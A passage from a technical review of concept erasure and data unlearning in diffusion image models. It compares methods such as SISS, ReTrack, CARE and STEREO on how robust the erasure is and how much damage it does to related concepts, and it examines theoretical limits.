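| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
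| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise the range as 200 to 600 images and conclude that the models cannot imitate concepts with fewer than 200. But their figures for artists include 112, 185 and 198, so 200 is not a safe limit even for these models.

People's judgements broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings matched the estimated threshold in 82.5% of cases. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles matched it in 95% of cases.

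The method assumes that the names in a group differ in no relevant way except how many images they have, and that every image contributes equally to what the model learns. Some exceptions show how these assumptions can fail. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 images, yet the model imitated her well. A search for "Thandie Newton" found another 12,177. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but the model imitated her poorly, perhaps because she appeared alone in only six.

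These thresholds leave a filter little room for error. LAION-2B-en, which the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on, has 2.3 billion image–text pairs. If 1% of them showed an unwanted concept, a filter that caught 99.9% of those would still leave 23,000, about 60 times the threshold for celebrities. The data has about 213,000 Van Gogh images, so a filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of them to leave fewer than 112.

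The thresholds also apply only to prompts that use a name. The model may still learn Newton's face from a picture whose caption doesn't name her, and an optimised embedding could then produce it without her name. A concept could therefore need far fewer training pictures to be recoverable by sampling-time optimisation than by ordinary prompting, but no one has measured how many.

### Drawing something absent from the data

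A model may still be able to draw a concept that was perfectly filtered out of its training data. For example, a model that has seen red circles, blue circles and red triangles may draw a blue triangle when asked. Black Forest Labs gives this as one reason for filtering, since users might otherwise combine lawful features into an unlawful image. Stability AI faced the same problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Fortune reported that its founder told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images.

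Guidance arithmetic suggests how a model might combine the parts. If a state $x_t$ provides separate evidence for a colour $a$ and a shape $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\epsilon(x_t,a,b) \approx \epsilon(x_t) + [\epsilon(x_t,a)-\epsilon(x_t)] + [\epsilon(x_t,b)-\epsilon(x_t)]$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, and each bracketed term is one attribute's contribution. A network that has learned both contributions can add them without having seen the combination. But training data without blue triangles does not determine what the network should predict for one, so whether it combines the parts depends on how it generalises.

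In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size. They left some combinations out of the training data and then asked the models to draw them. The models learned to draw the missing combinations, but later than those in the training data, and much later when a component was rare in the data.

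The ability also appeared abruptly, because a model has to get every part of the combination right at once. A model that gets each of three attributes right 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right 51% of the time. At 95% for each attribute, it gets all three right 86% of the time. The next generation of models may therefore easily draw a combination that the current one can't, even if developers filter the data just as strictly.

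In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues found that at one stage of training, direct interventions could make a model manipulate a concept but plain prompts could not yet. Even a model that has never seen a combination might therefore produce it under sampling-time optimisation, so its recovery rate need not be near zero.

To keep a model from assembling a concept from its parts, a developer must also remove some of those parts from the training data, as Stability AI did. This is feasible when one part is easy to identify and the model can do without it. It is harder for a church, because walls, windows and towers appear in many other pictures.

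### Removing the influence of chosen images

Data unlearning aims to approximate retraining with a fraction of the compute. The developer lists the training images to forget and fine-tunes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) explicitly allows the model to keep producing whatever it could have inferred from the remaining images.

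Their method starts from an identity. Let $X$ be the $n$ training images and $A$ the $k$ images to forget. The average loss on the images to keep is

$$L_{X\setminus A} = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A$$

For example, if four images have an average loss of 3 and the image to forget has a loss of 6, the other three have an average loss of (12 − 6)/3 = 2. Because of the minus sign, training on the images to keep is the same as training on all the images while performing gradient ascent on those to forget.

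In practice the two sides behave differently. Fine-tuning only on the images to keep rarely visits states near the forgotten ones, so it forgets slowly, while gradient ascent alone ruins the model. Their method, Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS), uses one noisy image $m$ for both terms. It takes an image $x$ from the whole dataset and an image $f$ to forget, and draws $m$ from the mixture

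$$q_\lambda(m) = (1-\lambda)\,q(m\mid x) + \lambda\,q(m\mid f)$$

where $q(m\mid x)$ is the probability density of getting $m$ by adding noise to $x$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{n-k}\,\frac{q(m\mid x)}{q_\lambda(m)}\,\lVert \epsilon_x-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\rVert^2 - (1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,\frac{q(m\mid f)}{q_\lambda(m)}\,\lVert \epsilon_f-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_f$ are the noises that would turn $x$ and $f$ into $m$, and a larger $s$ strengthens the forgetting. The density ratios correct for the way $m$ was drawn. Neither ratio can exceed 2 when $\lambda=0.5$, but the second has no upper limit when $\lambda=0$, a setting Alberti and colleagues found numerically unstable on Stable Diffusion.

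The SISS paper presents it as the first method of this kind with theoretical guarantees. Its loss is guaranteed to equal the loss on the images to keep, but only when $s=0$, and the paper's experiments use a larger value. Even with equal losses, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may not produce the weights that retraining would.

### Comparing SISS with a retrained model

Alberti and colleagues compared erasure directly with retraining in one small experiment. They trained a model on handwritten digits plus one picture of a T-shirt, repeated until it made up 1% of the data, and then tried to remove the T-shirt. The next table gives the share of T-shirts among 30,720 generated images and the T-shirt picture's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the picture is less probable under the model. It also gives the Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied the images are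 and is better when higher.

| Model | Training steps | T-shirts | Negative log-likelihood | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,500 | 0.74% | 1.00 | 9.6 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 117,500 | 0% | 6.17 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned on digits only | 300 | 0.04% | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| SISS | 300 | 0% | 8.09 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | – | 15.79 | 1.3 |

After fine-tuning on digits, the model generates T-shirts almost as rarely as a retrained model does, but it still assigns the T-shirt nearly the same likelihood as the original model did. SISS overshoots, making the T-shirt less likely than it is under a model trained without T-shirts. Alberti and colleagues count this as an improvement on retraining, but their stated aim was to match the retrained model, and an unusually low likelihood could itself reveal which picture was removed.

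The larger models had no retrained version for comparison. The test on a model of celebrity faces was to add a moderate amount of noise to a photograph of a face and let the model restore it. After SISS, the restored face's similarity to the original photograph fell from 0.87 to 0.36, with no loss of general image quality. We can't tell whether 0.36 is low enough, because the noisy photograph still contains part of the face. Running the same test on a face that was never in the training data would have given a reference value without any retraining.

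On Stable Diffusion, SISS stopped the model from reproducing memorised training images for almost 90% of 45 prompts. A prompt counted as a success if none of its 16 generated images was a copy and their quality was acceptable. However, a prompt that still produced a copy 17% of the time would pass the no-copy condition in one test out of twenty.

Data unlearning also needs examples of what to forget and what to keep. Alberti and colleagues generated both from the model. When *Finding DoRI* (2025) applied SISS to 112 memorised images, it could not assemble the two sets for nine of them. For a broad concept such as nudity, listing the images to forget raises the same problem as filtering, because some images will be missed and others wrongly included.

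### Redirecting towards the nearest remaining images

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrack*, dispense with gradient ascent. They add noise to an image to forget and train the network to denoise the result towards similar images that it may keep. Using the report's notation for noise levels, the loss for a noisy state $x_t$ is

$$\sum_{r} w_r\,\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \frac{x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,r}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\right\rVert^2, \qquad w_r = \frac{q(x_t\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}q(x_t\mid r')}$$

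where $r$ runs over the nearest neighbours of the forgotten image, usually ten. A second term applies ordinary training to the images to keep.

Suppose each image is a single number, the image to forget is 3, and its neighbours are 2 and 5. The noise level is low, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and almost no shrinking of the image. With 3 left out of the training data, the weights at state 3.2 are about 0.97 for 2 and 0.03 for 5, so the target for the clean image is about 2.1. The sampling trajectory that used to end at 3 now ends near 2.

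This redirects the sampling trajectory, but towards a principled target. If the sum ran over all the remaining images, the best prediction would match that of an ideal network trained only on those images, at the same state. ESD's target has no such interpretation. However, a real retrained network would generalise instead of steering towards individual training images, so its predictions would differ from this ideal.

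In the T-shirt experiment, ReTrack produced no T-shirts in 50,000 images after 50 steps, while SISS produced them in 0.05% of images. On celebrity faces, the similarity between restored pictures and the originals was 0.41 with ReTrack and 0.50 with SISS, but results varied so much between faces that the difference may not be meaningful. The main experiments have no retrained model for comparison.

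### Unlearning without the remaining data

SISS and ReTrack both need images to keep. Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, use only the images to forget, $D_f$. They treat the weights as uncertain and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta\mid D_r) \propto \frac{P(\theta\mid D_r,D_f)}{P(D_f\mid\theta)}$$

The left side describes the weights one might get by retraining on the remaining data $D_r$. The right side starts from the weights of the existing model and favours those that make the forgotten images improbable. After simplification, this becomes the loss

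$$L = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\bigl[c_t\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\bigr] + \gamma\sum_i\frac{(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $c_t$ weights the steps. The first term is gradient ascent. The second pulls each weight $\theta_i$ back towards its original value $\mu_i$, more strongly when $\sigma_i$, the uncertainty about that weight, is small. The simplification treats all weights as independent, which Panda and colleagues acknowledge may not hold.

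The method had trouble forgetting a whole class without damaging other images. For the digit 1, one pass through the data removed 75% of the unwanted images with an FID of 14.43. Five passes removed all of them, but the FID rose to 218.83. In place of retraining, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the original model for one pass on the remaining data, which is only a weak substitute. Even so, this baseline removed more unwanted images and gave a better FID than their method in all six of their main comparisons. Their method is therefore mainly useful when the remaining data is unavailable.

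### Components that can be dropped

A developer who expects removal requests can prepare for them by training separate networks on separate parts of the data. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2024) do this for diffusion models in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*. If part $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of the data and $p_i$ is its density of noisy images, the combined prediction is

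$$\epsilon(x_t) = \sum_i w_i(x_t)\,\epsilon_i(x_t), \qquad w_i(x_t) = \frac{\pi_i\,p_i(x_t)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(x_t)}$$

Forgetting part of the training data means deleting the network trained on it and rescaling the weights given to the other networks so that they sum to 1. If three networks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining networks were never trained on the deleted data, so no search can recover anything that only the deleted network had learned.

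This actually removes the concept only if the developer put every picture of it into the same part. Churches also appear in the background of street scenes and holiday photographs, so they would end up in several parts unless a filter found them first. The guarantee also fails if all the networks start from a pretrained model that was trained on the concept. Each network also learns from less data, and running several takes more computation.

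### Training a fresh network on a suppressed model's outputs

Distillation trains a new network to imitate an existing one. In the small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, distillation left far less of an erased concept than weight editing did. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in language models, which is only indirect evidence about image models.

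Lee and colleagues first trained a model that had an unwanted ability to imitate one that had never learned it. The two models' outputs came to match, but a little fine-tuning soon restored the ability. When they instead trained a randomly initialised network on the outputs of a model whose unwanted ability had been suppressed, the network learned the intended behaviour without the hidden ability. Similarly, a network edited with ReTrack may still contain the erased concept in its weights, even if it makes the same predictions as a retrained one.

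Lee and colleagues also tested a version that needs less compute, which partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights with noise before the imitation begins. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, at its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

For an image model, the result would depend on which states the new network learns from. The suppressed model might no longer respond to the word "church" but still complete a half-formed church. If the training states include half-formed churches, the new network will learn to complete them too. Starting from random weights removes only the abilities that the suppressed model doesn't demonstrate during training.

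Developers of image models already use distillation, mostly to speed up sampling, but they often keep the original weights. *Haste Makes Waste?*, for instance, distilled Flux into a faster model by training adapters on top of it. There is no reason to expect a model made this way to lose concepts the original had learned.

### Teaching the concept again

None of these methods stops someone from fine-tuning the model on new pictures of the concept. According to The Decoder, when users complained about the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI's founder replied that they could fine-tune sexual content back in. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from 2022, can teach a model a particular person from three to five photographs. Verma and colleagues' thresholds of several hundred images therefore apply to general training, and are a poor guide to how many pictures a user needs for fine-tuning.

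Fine-tuning is a different threat from sampling-time optimisation because it changes the weights and brings in new examples, so it can succeed on a model that has never seen the concept. Filtering the training data can only make fine-tuning slower or more expensive. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and compute that a user would need, but it did not measure this in its tests.

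The best evidence that filtering can slow relearning is again indirect, because it comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

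The filtered language models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. The closest equivalent for an image model is a search that uses target pictures, which can supply much of what the filter kept out. Image models may also relearn faster than these language models did, because they can learn from a few photographs how to combine parts they can already generate.

Relearning can still help distinguish redirection from removal if the test compares how fast models learn the concept. If an erased model and a held-out model are trained on the same new pictures and the erased model needs far fewer steps, it had probably kept part of the concept. If both learn equally fast, the concept's return is not evidence against the erasure.

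## The cost to image quality and other concepts

A diffusion model draws churches and castles with many of the same features, such as stone walls, arches and towers. An edit that weakens those features makes castles worse too, while an edit that only redirects the word "church" can leave castles unchanged. Stronger erasure therefore risks more damage to other concepts, although it isn't always clear what should count as damage.

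Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's, and whether the effect should run in only one direction. They leave the question open and add that current methods would not allow that much control. The held-out standard suggests that the erased model should imitate Munch about as well as a model trained without Van Gogh's pictures, which would still learn from Munch's. A developer who instead wants to suppress everything that resembles a Van Gogh has to accept losing some of the model's ability to imitate Munch.

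### Robustness against accuracy on other concepts

For each erased concept, Lu and colleagues also used the edited model to generate images of the other 12 concepts in their study. The table shows a classifier's accuracy on those images alongside the rate at which an optimised embedding recovered the erased concept.

| Method | Accuracy on other concepts | Recovery with optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
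| UCE | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| RECE | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| ESD-x | 71.3% | 65.9% |
| ESD-u | 70.4% | 31.8% |
| Task vector | 60.4% | 6.2% |
| STEREO | 52.8% | 6.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% | 0.6% |

The study reports no accuracy for the unedited model on this test, but in the completion test the classifier recognised 78.0% of the unedited model's own images of the same objects. Against that rough baseline, UCE lowered accuracy by about three points and gradient ascent by about 26.

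The rankings by accuracy and by resistance to recovery are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.93. However, RECE beats ESD-x on both measures, and task vectors beat STEREO on both. RECE leads by only 0.4 points in accuracy, with standard deviations of about two points, and task vectors lead by only 0.1 points in recovery.

The results change when the recovery rates come from a different probe, the adversarial prompt search. RECE then beats ESD-x, ESD-u and task vectors, and STEREO beats gradient ascent. Only RECE's narrow win over ESD-x appears under both probes.

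Robust edits tend to do more damage across the seven methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but this doesn't prove that the damage is unavoidable. UCE and RECE are closely related, as are the two versions of ESD, so there are fewer than seven independent cases. Each method was also tested at only one strength, and a weaker STEREO edit might resist recovery almost as well with less damage. The other concepts include golf balls and chainsaws, which have little in common with a church, so the test provides little evidence about damage to concepts similar to the erased one.

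### Similar and paired concepts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark for testing how erasing a concept affects its neighbours. It covers more than 100 concepts. For example, it tests a model on tigers and lynxes after "cat" is erased, and on Cézanne after Van Gogh is erased. It also includes pairs that people mention together although they look different, such as sun and moon or lock and key.

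The researchers applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, they used more than ten prompts and generated ten images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt. The percentages should be low in the first column and high in the others.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
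|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE preserved other concepts best but erased the least. MACE erased objects more thoroughly than ESD without doing more damage to similar objects, so some of ESD's damage was avoidable. The losses among paired concepts, such as key and lock, also look avoidable, because the two objects need not share any visual features. These losses probably occur because the two words appear in similar captions, so an edit to the text pathway affects both.

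Individual results vary widely around these averages. When UCE erased "goat", accuracy fell from 99% to 37% on sheep but only from 99% to 96% on bighorn sheep. When Receler erased "cat", accuracy on tigers fell from 100% to 27%. Accuracy on houses and hot-air balloons was still perfect with all five methods.

Amara and colleagues measured prompt fidelity with Gecko, in which a language model turns the prompt into questions and answers them from the image. On prompts without the erased concept, the unedited model averaged 77.6, UCE 74.3, AdvUnlearn 68.6 and MACE 67.9.

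A concept can also stay recognisable while the picture gets worse. The researchers measured image quality with a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to images with fewer distortions. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4. This was slightly below the scores for MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6), even though UCE kept similar objects the most recognisable on average. Eleven people who compared UCE's images with the originals also preferred the originals for quality and found fewer distortions in them.

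A retention set can only partly limit such damage. When the researchers added tigers, panthers and other relatives of the cat to it, images of those animals improved but kept some distortions, and cats gradually returned to the model's output. The evidence is a set of sample images, but it matches what Moon and colleagues found with Pikachu when they protected more prompts.

### How average scores hide local damage

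Most erasure papers report FID over thousands of everyday captions. The score depends only on the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each image set's features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Suppose a share $p$ of the captions names a neighbour of the erased concept, and the edit moves the features of those images by a vector $\delta$. The mean then moves by only $p\delta$, which adds $p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the first term. If one caption in 100 names a neighbour, this is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if every image moved by $\delta$. The second term is also computed over the whole set, so it dilutes local changes too.

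In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) reject FID for another reason. The network that computes its features was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and may represent other subjects poorly. Their benchmark, EraseEval, gives four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them by a geometric mean, so one very poor score greatly lowers the total. The first score measures whether the concept is gone and also compares captions of the images generated before and after erasure, since a prompt for an erased celebrity should still produce a person. The second uses prompts that only hint at the concept. The last two measure prompt fidelity and image quality on everyday captions.

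Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. For objects, ten of the methods kept at least 96% of the original CLIP score on everyday captions, and nine scored at least 0.94 for image quality. SDD, a fine-tuning method, fell short on both measures, scoring 0.365 and 0. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that the other methods hardly affect other concepts, but everyday captions are a poor test of that. Receler had the best total for both objects and styles, with a quality score of 0.99 for styles, yet in EraseBench it cut accuracy on artists similar to the erased one from 69.0% to 22.8%.

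The caption comparison is not very sensitive either. For styles, all 11 methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on it, including SDD, whose images had collapsed.

### Erasing only what a concept does not share

A more precise method might remove what distinguishes a concept from its neighbours and leave the shared features in place. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, published such a method, CARE, in July 2026. It builds on AdaVD, which changes the value vectors in cross-attention during sampling. AdaVD subtracts from each value $v$ its component along the erased concept's value $t$. CARE replaces $t$ with another direction $d$:

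$$v' = v - g\,\frac{d^{\top}v}{d^{\top}d}\,d, \qquad d = \Bigl(\frac{1}{M}B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Bigr)^{-1}t$$

The rows of $B$ are the values of $M$ concepts to keep, usually six. The gate $g$ opens when $v$ is similar to $t$. The matrix inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts share, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects those parts more.

In the earlier example with "church" at (0.6, 0.8) and "tower" at (1, 0), AdaVD with its gate fully open acts like the unprotected projection, which moved "tower" to (0.64, −0.48). If CARE protects "tower" with $\gamma=0.2$, then $d=(0.5, 4)$, "tower" moves to (0.98, −0.12), and "church" moves to (0.49, −0.06). CARE preserves "tower" by leaving most of what the two concepts share, which also leaves about half of the value for "church".

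Upman and colleagues measured FID separately for each concept to be kept, which avoids the dilution. When the actor Bruce Lee was erased, the CLIP score for Lee fell to 18.42 with CARE and 20.67 with AdaVD, while the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. When Van Gogh was erased, the FID for Caravaggio was 4.80 with CARE and 6.84 with AdaVD.

The results for cartoon characters are less clear. When Snoopy was erased, images of SpongeBob had a better FID with CARE than with AdaVD (7.42 against 8.56), but CARE lowered their CLIP score from 27.30 to 22.74, while AdaVD hardly changed it. Upman and colleagues treat the CLIP score as secondary and don't discuss the drop. The low score may be an error in the table, since it was 27.24 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey Mouse.

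They describe $\gamma$ as a way to adjust the balance between erasing and preserving, but its effect was abrupt in their test on Bruce Lee. The CLIP score fell from 30.01 at $\gamma=0.1$, close to the unedited model's 30.77, to 17.19 at $\gamma=0.2$. Erasure was weakest when the protected concepts were closely related to Lee, which raised the score from 17.19 to 22.88.

Upman and colleagues tested CARE only with ordinary prompts, not with adversarial prompts, optimised embeddings, searches over the starting noise or partly drawn images. CARE also changes only the text's contribution, and users of an open-weight model can leave CARE out, as they can SAeUron. Its results therefore show a better trade-off between preservation and redirection, not between preservation and robust erasure. *AEGIS* (2026), which tries to erase robustly without a retention set, measures robustness with an adversarial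 prompt search.

### Erasing many concepts at once

Small losses compound when a developer erases many concepts. If each erasure independently preserved 99% of the model's accuracy on another concept, 100 erasures would preserve 37%. Real edits overlap, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the collapse that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues saw in UCE between 100 and 500 erased artists.

The table, from the comparison in Upman and colleagues, gives the FID for Pikachu over the first few increases in the number of erased cartoon characters. Every method was supposed to keep Pikachu.

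| Method | One erased | Two erased | Three erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 29.7 | 39.6 | 51.2 |
| MACE | 82.0 | 110.7 | 99.7 |
| AdaVD | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| CARE | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

CARE preserved Pikachu well but had trouble erasing Mickey Mouse along with the others. Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 in both combinations, compared with 19.9 and 19.7 for AdaVD.

The distortion of similar objects also depends on which concepts a developer erases together. Amara and colleagues found that erasing a concept with its paraphrases gave a better average distortion score for similar objects (78.3) than erasing it alone (71.9) or with unrelated concepts (71.4).

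### What theory proves about the limits

The clearest theorem concerns stored data, not image generators. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers a set of representations $X$, such as word embeddings, and an attribute $A$, such as gender. A function turns each $X$ into a new representation $Z$, and erasure is perfect if $Z$ carries no information about $A$. Because $Z$ depends only on $X$, the chain rule for mutual information gives

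$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X\mid A)$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term cannot exceed $H(X\mid A)$, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known, so $Z$ keeps at most that much information about $X$.

Suppose there are eight equally likely words, four male and four female. Identifying a word takes three bits, or two if its gender is already known ($H(X\mid A) = 2$), so perfect erasure loses at least one bit. Merging each male word with a female counterpart loses exactly that bit, so in this example erasure doesn't have to lose any information beyond the concept itself.

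The proof assumes a finite set of representations, each in at most one group. But a photograph can show both a church and a street, and erasure in a diffusion model changes which images the model generates rather than hiding an attribute of stored vectors. The theorem therefore does not quantify the damage to Stable Diffusion.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) states a theorem that removing all information about a concept from an image model must reduce fidelity, because a network of limited capacity uses the same weights for other prompts. Shared weights are a good reason to expect damage, but they alone don't prove it, because changes to several weights can cancel out on other prompts.

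Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, offer a more specific bound. They treat each concept as a region in the space of cross-attention activations at one layer. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the erased concept's region that other concepts also occupy. If no prompt produces the erased concept with a probability above $\varepsilon$, they argue, then the edit must shift the activations of other concepts by an average of at least

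$$\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. On this account, perfect erasure without side effects is impossible whenever regions overlap.

The proof assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap, but $\kappa$ is a share of the erased concept's region. The estimate of $\kappa$ for "horse" is 0.81. Of the 64 other concepts in the test vocabulary, seven are neighbours of the horse, and Wang and colleagues treat the overlap with the rest as negligible. At most about 11% of prompts could then fall in the overlap, far short of the required 81%. The assumption might hold for an average over neighbours alone.

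The smoothness assumption also narrows what the theorem covers. It implies that two prompts with identical activations produce horse images equally often. A donkey prompt with the same activations as a horse prompt must therefore already produce horses, and erasing horses must change its output. The proof extends this conclusion to prompts that are only close to the horse region, but by the same assumption, the necessary change in output gets smaller with distance from that region.

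### Which losses are necessary

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much accuracy each edited model kept on the erased concept's neighbours. With STEREO, the retained accuracy fell steadily as the estimated overlap rose, and they read this as support for the theorem. However, many of the neighbours on the paper's own lists are examples of the erased concept.

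| Erased concept | Estimated overlap | Neighbours that belong to it | Neighbour accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | None clearly | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% |

The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can no longer generate dogs should fail on all of them, so an accuracy of 1.8% is close to perfect. This also explains much of the trend, because concepts with higher overlap have a larger share of neighbours that belong to the erased concept. Across five further concepts and four methods, average neighbour accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

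Erasing cats and castles did more damage than the definitions of those concepts require. Of the five concepts neighbouring cat, only kitten is a cat, and the others are lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. A model could lose kittens entirely and still keep 80% of its accuracy on these five, but STEREO kept 27.6%.

Other methods erased as much as STEREO with less damage. Averaged over the five concepts, STEREO kept 18.0% of neighbour accuracy, and the erased concept appeared in 3.5% of images from indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. Safe Latent Diffusion kept 58.8%, and the concept appeared in only 0.5%. Most of STEREO's damage was therefore unnecessary for this level of resistance to indirect prompts, but some of it may still be necessary to resist optimised embeddings, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

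Erasure can damage neighbouring concepts in newer models too. On Flux, ESD kept only 36–41% of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts after erasing dogs, cats or castles, but at least 95% on unrelated ones.

A model trained without the erased concept would help show which losses to related concepts outside it are unavoidable. If a model trained without cats also drew tigers badly, drawing tigers would depend on what the model learns from cats, and no precise edit could be expected to do better. If it drew tigers well, the damage would come from the erasure method. Stable Diffusion 2.0 got worse at drawing people after its developer filtered out sexual images, which shows that leaving images out of training can harm related concepts.
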